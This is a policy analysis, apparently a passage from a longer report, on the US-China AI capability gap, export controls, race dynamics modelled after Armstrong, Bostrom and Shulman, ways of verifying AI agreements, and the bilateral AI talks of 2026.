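RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year. Around the same time, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast that China would lag by three to six months through 2028. It expected China to make up for having a fifth as many chips by putting two thirds of them into one national project, starting in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations and SemiAnalysis made forecasts about Huawei.

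| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| RAND: China matches American models in 2025 | Level on some public tests, months behind overall |
| AI Futures Project: lag of three to six months | About right for Kimi K3, too short for DeepSeek V4 |
| AI Futures Project: China starts to pool its chips in 2026 | The best models still came from competing companies |
| Council on Foreign Relations: Huawei makes 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, at most | Epoch expects just under 4% |
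| SemiAnalysis: Huawei makes under 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign memory | Epoch expects 1.5 million, half of them with slower memory |

The forecast of a steady lag did best, even though one of its main assumptions was wrong. Forecasts of a growing American lead did no better than forecasts of parity. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, said in mid-2026 that he was surprised the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers had. He still expects their lead to grow.

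These results deserve some weight, but they come from a period when Chinese labs could rent American chips and query American models fairly freely. A forecast for 2027 has to allow for the possibility that they will lose access to both.

### Equal models, unequal numbers of agents

If a Chinese model matched the best American one tomorrow, the United States could still do far more with it. The number of agents that a country can run at once is roughly:

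agents = computing power for inference / (computing power per token × tokens per second per agent)

Epoch estimates that about seven times as much AI computing power is in the United States as in China. If both countries used the same model and the same share of their chips for inference, the United States could run about seven times as many agents. If the Chinese model needed twice as many tokens per task, the United States could finish about 14 times as many tasks. A Chinese model with fewer active parameters would reduce that advantage, which is one reason efficient models matter so much to Chinese companies.

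RAND compares these agents to remote employees and argues that the number of them is a better measure of AI leadership than the quality of the best model. (RAND put the American advantage at about ten times. Its own chart, with 77% of computing power in the United States and 12% in China, gives a figure closer to six.)

In peacetime, the advantage is smaller than it looks, because American data centres also serve customers in other countries. Seven times as many agents will also not produce seven times as much useful work if companies are slow to adopt them or if the work depends on factories and laboratories. Anthropic worries that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster across its economy and armed forces.

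The number of agents matters more for some tasks than for others. A country that wants to search all of its software for flaws, or run thousands of research projects, needs as many as it can get. A criminal who wants to break into one poorly defended network may need only a few. The American advantage in chips therefore protects much better against falling behind economically than against misuse of a strong Chinese model.

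### If AI speeds up AI research

Of all the uses of agents, AI research could change the forecast most. *Recursive self-improvement* means using AI to help build the next generation of AI. Labs have done this to some extent for years. Rhodium Group thinks the full version, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be near.

Tadepalli's formula for software progress shows how this could widen the gap. With human researchers, having a tenth of the chips slows a lab by a factor of 2.8. If agents do the research, the amount of labour also depends on chips, and the effects of less labour and less research compute multiply:

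10^0.55 × 10^0.45 = 10

The lab would then progress ten times more slowly, unless it could learn from the leader.

The leader's advantage in ability can grow even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Suppose AI makes research three times as fast once a lab reaches a certain level, and the follower reaches that level six months after the leader. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 18 months. If the follower then speeds up by the same amount, it stays six months behind, but those six months now represent three times as much progress. The lag in months grows only if the follower speeds up less. If its research becomes only twice as fast, the lag grows by four months every year.

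This argument holds only if AI takes over most of the research process, including deciding which experiments are worth running, and if extra agents remain useful when there are not enough chips to test all their ideas. The AI Futures Project estimated that, because of this chip shortage, a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best human, would speed up progress only 25 times. That would still be a very large acceleration, and it would favour whoever has more chips.

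The leader also has to stop its discoveries from spreading, which is difficult. Strict security would reduce leaks, but the AI Futures Project points out that it could also drive researchers away and slow the leader down. Distillation is easier to prevent, since a company can keep its best model for internal use, but the company would then give up the revenue from selling that model.

Chinese labs can also use their own models for research. Kimi K3 is good at writing low-level code for AI chips, so at least part of the speed-up is already available to Moonshot.

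In April 2026 Epoch AI thought that the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. Yet when K3.1 Pro came out in October, it matched an American model released seven weeks earlier. Faster American research may yet lengthen the lag, but it had not done so by then, at least on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index.

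American companies might also choose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

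A two-week delay per model would barely affect the gap with China. A delay of 60 to 90 days for every American lab could matter if AI were doing most of the research by then, because it would equal a large part of a five-month lead. Rhodium Group explains that this is why people who want to slow American development also tend to want tighter controls on China.

### Money, electricity and supply chains

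Chinese labs have much less revenue to spend on catching up. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $105 billion a year by August 2026, according to Epoch AI. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of that, which would be roughly $10 billion.

Revenue matters because chips are expensive. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu each spent more on computing power than on everything else combined. Each company's total spending was two to three times its revenue, so investors had to cover between half and two thirds of it. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight labs to have funding trouble first, possibly before the end of 2026, and expected the effects on their models to show three to nine months later. Alibaba and ByteDance are in less danger because they have other businesses.

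Electricity is one of China's strengths. JPMorganChase lists the country's "vast energy infrastructure" among the reasons it is a formidable competitor. But the AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough electricity through 2028. China's advantage would matter more if its chipmakers solved their memory problem. China could then run large numbers of inefficient chips while American companies waited for grid connections.

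Epoch AI traced semiconductors through both economies and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to chip supply shocks, including a crisis over Taiwan. Such a crisis would not necessarily widen the AI gap. The estimate covers chips used throughout the economy, whereas the best AI chips depend on a few factories, and a conflict over Taiwan would threaten Nvidia's supplier more directly than Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict there would threaten the future of the American AI industry.

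American chipmakers also need Chinese supplies. More than 5% of their equipment and materials come from China, which has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Beijing could use this reliance to retaliate against tighter controls.

### Whether export controls preserve the lead

Supporters and critics of export controls are often talking about different periods. Supporters want to limit China's computing power in the next few years, and critics worry about a China that no longer needs American chips in the 2030s. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis accepts both points. In remarks quoted by ICLE, an American law and economics centre, he expects the restrictions to help China win in the long term unless AI has a large effect sooner.

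The best evidence that the controls work comes from the companies they affect. Lin's complaint about scarce computing power and Moonshot's fears about its release schedule would make little sense if Chinese labs could easily replace American chips. The strong models these labs have released despite the controls are weaker evidence against this than they seem. RAND notes that the controls hurt the whole industry more than any single training run, and that they were poorly enforced, as when Huawei obtained its dies from TSMC.

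The Cipher Brief argues that the controls bought time but also pushed China into building an independent industry. Chinese chipmakers' 41% share of their home market in 2025 and Huawei's heavy spending on chipmaking equipment fit this view. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* describes the gap in memory as "one cycle, not one decade". That looks too optimistic, because Futurum expected CXMT to ship advanced HBM in 2026, but in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

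It is harder to show that the controls caused this growth. Anthropic points out that China launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls. Beijing also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and H200 when Washington allowed them, which weakens Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang's argument that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Still, government plans do not create customers for Chinese chips, and before the controls, a Chinese lab that could buy Nvidia's best chips had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software.

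The Institute for Progress considered whether selling China a stronger Nvidia chip, the B30A, would slow Huawei down. In theory it could take customers away from Chinese chipmakers, but it would also give up part of the American advantage in computing power. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 put numbers on this trade-off:

| American policy | American advantage if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
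|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms rent through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Suppose the critics are right that strict controls make Chinese chipmaking grow quickly and that looser ones would have kept its growth slow. The American advantage in computing power would then be 12 times in 2027 with strict controls and 7 times with looser ones. In 2030 it would be 5 times under either policy. On these figures, strict controls would not leave the United States with a smaller advantage than looser ones before 2030. The critics would have to base their case on what happens after that, or on the revenue that American companies lose in the meantime.

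The AI Futures Project doubts even the long-term argument. It expects China to make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, but only in the late 2030s if the controls also properly cover chipmaking equipment and components. That seems right for lithography, where China is furthest behind, but less certain for memory, where it already has the wafers and needs better yields.

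Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between its two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. In that case, China's lag would probably grow by a few months in 2027 and 2028, and after that it would depend on China's domestic memory production. A two-year American lead would require much more than the current rules.

### Signs to watch

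Any single release can shorten the lag for a few weeks, so these signs are more useful together than separately.

| Date | What to look for | Forecast it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Moonshot releases a new major model, six months after Kimi K3 | Steady |
| After 17 February 2027 | Chinese companies lose their large foreign clusters when the deadline for licences passes | Widening |
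| End of February 2027 | A Moonshot model passes Anthropic's best on Artificial Analysis' index | Closing |
| End of March 2027 | Zhipu has still not released GLM-5.5 | Widening |
| July 2027 | Moonshot has gone a year without a new major model | Widening |
| September 2027 | Chinese start-ups have cut back on training for lack of money | Widening |
| End of 2027 | DeepSeek has trained V5 mainly on Huawei chips, and it is within six months of the frontier on held-out tests | Steady |
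| End of 2027 | The lag on the ECI has stayed below three months for half a year | Closing |
| End of 2027 | The lag on the ECI has stayed above ten months for half a year | Widening |
| End of 2028 | CXMT makes HBM from 100,000 wafers a month with yields close to SK Hynix's | Closing after 2028 |

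## Working out what the gap means for cooperation

China's lag of several months, which will probably grow a little in 2027 and 2028, can be used to argue for opposite policies. Some people want the United States to widen its lead so that it has time to be careful. Others think two closely matched countries have the most to gain from an agreement. We can test the logic of both positions with simple models and compare them with the record of the two governments' talks on AI since 2023.

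### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

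Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. The follower can let the leader win, or it can cut its own precautions until it overtakes. If s is the leader's safety, these choices are worth:

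letting the leader win: s × (1 − e)

overtaking: slightly less than s − lead

The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than:

s = lead / e

This is the most safety that the leader can afford, up to the maximum of 1.

If a lab could save ten months by dropping all precautions (an invented figure), a three-month lead would equal 0.3. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could then choose a safety of up to 0.6 without prompting the follower to race. At 0.6, letting the leader win would be worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to the follower. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.30. If the leader chose a safety of 0.8 instead, letting it win would be worth 0.40, but the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.5, so it would race.

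| Lead | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90% | 80% |
| 3 months | 70% | 40% |
| 5 months | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

The model supports the claim that a large lead leaves room for caution and a small one makes both sides cut corners. It supports the case for better relations just as strongly, because halving the enmity between the two sides improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

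But the lead in the formula is over the *nearest* rival, which for an American company is usually another American company. Anthropic and OpenAI released their best models of summer 2026 a month apart. Even with an enmity of only 0.25 between them, a one-month lead leaves a 60% risk in this example. Holding China back would not give either company more time unless they also agreed to slow down together or a law required it. Amodei's proposed legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would address this, but a pause by Anthropic alone would not.

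The model also assumes that the leader uses its lead to improve safety, but the American government shows little sign of wanting to do this. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) reports that at the September 2026 summit with China, President Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

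In some ways, a country would lose less by slowing down than the model implies. Chinese labs catch up partly by copying American ones, so if American labs paused, Chinese labs would soon have less to copy. The real competition also has no single point at which the winner takes everything.

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and 67% if both know both capabilities. A team that learns it is just behind has a strong reason to take risks, and the leader then has to respond.

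By this logic, a widely believed report that China is only weeks behind could do harm even if true. Secrecy has a drawback too, according to the paper, because rivals who hide their progress find it harder to trust each other and reach agreements.

### Whether parity makes a deal easier

The race model leaves out negotiation, but a simple calculation can include it. Suppose a race has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster that ruins both countries, and otherwise the winner gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. Two equally matched countries each expect 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 from racing. An agreement that gives each country half the prize, or 0.50, is better for both.

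If the leader has a 90% chance of winning, it expects 0.72 from racing and the follower expects 0.08. The leader will now refuse an equal split, but both would gain from a split that gave the leader 80%. A deal is therefore still possible when the gap is large, but not on equal terms, which are usually the easiest to defend at home.

Disagreement about the gap damages cooperation more than the gap does. If Washington thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and Beijing thinks the odds are even, Washington will demand a share of at least 0.72 and Beijing at least 0.40. These add up to more than 1, so no agreement can satisfy both. Estimates of the lag in 2026 ranged from weeks to eight months, so each government can believe the figure it prefers.

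The follower also has to consider what it is agreeing to keep. The same limit can affect the two countries very differently:

| Limit on both countries | Effect on China |
|---|---|
| Maximum size of a training run | Can grow until it reaches the limit |
| Freeze on the number of AI chips | Keeps about a seventh of the American total |
| Pause on new models | Stays several months behind |
| Human control over weapons | No effect on its relative position |

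A limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run, for example, would probably let Moonshot use over four times as much compute as it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, assuming that model was trained on about 35 trillion tokens. A freeze on chips would be much harder for Beijing to accept, especially if it expects its own chipmakers to improve. China is already subject to export controls that it never agreed to, so it has reason to suspect that the next proposal has the same purpose.

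The history of the talks gives little reason to think that the two sides come together only at parity. They held their first official AI talks in May 2024, when Epoch AI's measure of the Chinese lag peaked at 14 months. Their 2026 agreements came when the gap was much smaller, but also after *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) had noted weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation. The table is a better guide to what they have agreed. The only restrictions both presidents have endorsed concern human control, and neither country loses its position by accepting them.

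### What Chinese-made chips do to the bargaining

The United States can offer China chips or threaten to withhold them, and both become less effective as China makes more of its own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200 while China built its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If he is right about both, Beijing is willing to accept worse chips now to escape American pressure later.

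Washington still has considerable leverage. Chips made in China provide only about a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies, and rented foreign chips provide slightly more. Rented chips are also a better bargaining tool than exported ones, because a foreign data centre can cut off a customer within hours, while chips already in China would stay there even if an agreement collapsed.

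How fast Chinese chipmaking grows determines when that leverage peaks. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for strict controls, the American advantage in computing power grows between 2027 and 2030 if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly, and falls by more than half if it expands quickly. An American government that expects fast expansion should want to negotiate soon, while a Chinese government that expects it can wait. If they expect slow expansion, the American government can wait and China should want to negotiate soon. Bessent is confident that China is many years behind, which gives him a reason not to hurry.

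### Checking that both sides keep an agreement

Most proposals for verification start with hardware, because AI chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make them. If every advanced chip came from Nvidia and TSMC, sales records would give a fairly good count. But China also produces chips, so an accurate count depends on Chinese records. Chinese production in 2025 was probably at least four times what the US Commerce Department estimated.

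Outside estimates are far too imprecise to detect cheating. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates of the computing power available to Chinese companies differ by 3 million H100-equivalents. That difference is large enough to hide around 90 clusters of 33,000 H100s, each able to complete 10²⁶ operations in three months.

Inspectors inside the factories could do much better. They would naturally count high-bandwidth memory, since it is scarce and few Chinese companies can make it. But China would have to open some of its most sensitive factories, and the United States would have to offer something similar in return. Counting new memory would also miss the chips and foreign memory that Chinese companies have already stockpiled or smuggled in.

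Data centres are easier to find than chips, as Epoch AI's satellite images of Huawei's Horinger site show. At Horinger's efficiency, a cluster equal to 33,000 H100s would need about 70 megawatts, which is hard to conceal. But satellite images can't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

Several proposals would have the chips themselves provide evidence, as the location tracking in the Chip Security Act would. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, goes further and proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training, so that inspectors can check that the developer's declared training run could have produced it. This would work only if both countries trusted the hardware, but China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown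 functions in the H20. Millions of existing chips also lack the necessary features, and Huawei has no reason to add an American tracking system.

Even with a perfect count of training operations, a fixed limit would not work for long. Ho and colleagues' two estimates of algorithmic progress imply that, after two years, a training run at the limit could produce a model that would originally have taken 8 or 36 times as many operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a limit at that level would not have prevented them. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, or limit what models can do instead.

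Checking an agreement to limit what AI models can do would mean testing the models. China's open models make this easier, because anyone can test a model once its weights are public. A promise not to release models above a certain level of hacking ability would be fairly easy to check, although a violation would be detected only after the model's release. Checking a promise not to build such a model, or not to use it internally, would still require inspectors or whistleblowers.

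### Why American limits alone would leak

Clark points out that most AI safety policy assumes a small number of companies that can block dangerous requests and check who their customers are. That assumption fails once a strong model's weights are public, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model.

By Zhipu's own figures, its open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to the restricted Claude Mythos Preview on one 2026 hacking test within about four months. An American rule against releasing such models would have delayed public access to that ability by months, but not prevented it.

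Those months are still valuable. The British AI Security Institute, which Clark quotes, wrote that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before open models catch up. Companies can use the restricted model to find and fix flaws before then. The cost of running the largest models also excludes some attackers. Even compressed, a model as large as Kimi K3 takes about ten Ascend 950DTs just to store. A typical hobbyist can't afford that many, but a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent them.

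Washington has considered restricting Chinese open-weight models in the United States. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) lists this as one of three difficult questions for American policy after Kimi K3. A domestic ban might protect American companies from insecure software or competition. But it would not stop criminals in other countries from downloading the models, and it would make it harder for American defenders to study the models they are defending against.

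Containing dangerous abilities therefore requires the cooperation of at least the few Chinese developers whose models are near the frontier. This is a much smaller demand than a general slowdown. Some are already moving in that direction. Moonshot removed attack material from K3.1 Pro's training, and Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, though it may simply want to sell access.

#### What Chinese rules cover

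China regulates AI more heavily than the United States, but its binding rules concentrate on other dangers. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules forbid content that threatens the state, discriminates or spreads falsehoods. They do not apply to models a company uses only internally.

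Guidance from Chinese officials goes further. The second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, warns that AI could help with biological and chemical weapons and that humans could lose control of it, but the framework is not law. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, also signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

The results have been uneven. Zhipu had also signed a set of international commitments in Seoul in May 2024, yet according to Anthropic, GLM-5.3 still had weak safeguards. Moonshot became more careful in the three months between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. So a Chinese company can quickly become more careful, but its competitors have no clear obligation to do the same.

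### What the two governments have agreed

*中美AI“拐点”？* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CCTV, traces the talks back to a 2023 summit in San Francisco. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed AI's risks and global governance. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This remains the clearest commitment the two countries have made about AI, though it does not cover verification or the AI systems that advise the people who make that decision.

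Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. In Beijing in May, they agreed to hold official talks on AI. Fudan University (2026), in a commentary on the visit, called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". But *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the American think tank CSIS, noted that the official summaries did not mention competition over technology. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from CFR, another American think tank, said the new Board of Trade appeared to leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room".

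The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, in Washington, the presidents agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but the Chinese statement still used the term AI.

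In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, had told CCTV that he understood the channel was already operating.

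The two governments described their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differently. Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi called for the countries to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, but its report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), does not mention a military rule. Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" and added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

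*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how a military rule would work. The details matter because people can be involved throughout and still nearly act on an AI's mistake. According to a CNN report retold by CCTV, an American military analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a ship's cargo as nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the analyst's report and discovered that AI had helped to write it.

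#### The wider initiatives

China says it wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Its foreign ministry repeated this four days after Xi's September talks at the White House, when a reporter asked whether talks with Washington were enough (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. Both ideas would give more influence to developing countries, many of which use Chinese models, and less to a group of countries led by Washington.

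Three proposals in November 2026 came from elsewhere:

- Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call of 9 November, which promises outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Six countries and ten companies did, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).
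- UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked on 23 November for a global framework within a year, as Al Jazeera reported. This fits China's stated preference for the UN. It fits badly with Trump's position, since he had said four days earlier that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and "I won't allow that".
- Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and independent checks, the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November. Its call for human control resembles what both presidents say, which makes that part the easiest for them to support. The independent checks would be harder.

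Governments also agreed at a UN conference in Geneva on 21 November to begin drafting rules for autonomous weapons. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). A government that wanted to make the Shenzhen understanding binding could have used those negotiations to put it in writing.

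### Lead first or negotiate now

Bessent argues that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Anthropic also wants a longer lead. The strongest argument for this approach is that it doesn't depend on trusting Beijing or solving the verification problem. But a lead doesn't protect anyone from a Chinese model that is already good enough to attack a poorly defended network. A lead also makes AI development safer only if someone uses it for that purpose, and competition between American companies makes that less likely.

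Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a middle course in which companies would at first voluntarily give an American standards body up to 30 days to test their models before release. Clark reports that Hassabis sees this as a starting point for international standards. The proposal would give American negotiators something concrete to offer, but it would not bind any Chinese company in the meantime.

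Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, argues for negotiating now. He told CCTV that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over. The comparison fits accidents and loss of control, which would hurt both the United States and China, better than it fits economic and military competition, which each still hopes to win. Arms control was also easier to verify because satellites could count missiles.

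Chinese officials and commentators usually object to the idea of a race. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should use their own strengths "instead of guarding against each other". China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) urges both to abandon "zero-sum thinking" and warns that technological barriers raise the cost of innovation for everyone. The case for cooperation sounds sincere, but it is also a case for lifting export controls, which would help China catch up. Beijing's own restrictions on Nvidia's chips show that it guards against dependence too.

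The two camps disagree less about the next steps than about the final aim. A warning channel would not reduce either country's lead or require inspectors, and it would be useful whether China is two months behind or twelve. Exchanging methods for testing dangerous abilities would require only a little more, although each side would have to avoid teaching the other how to build a better weapon. A joint standard for what developers should remove or test before they publish weights would be more ambitious, and it would deal with the danger that American rules can't reach. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least settle who answers the channel and which incidents each country has to report.
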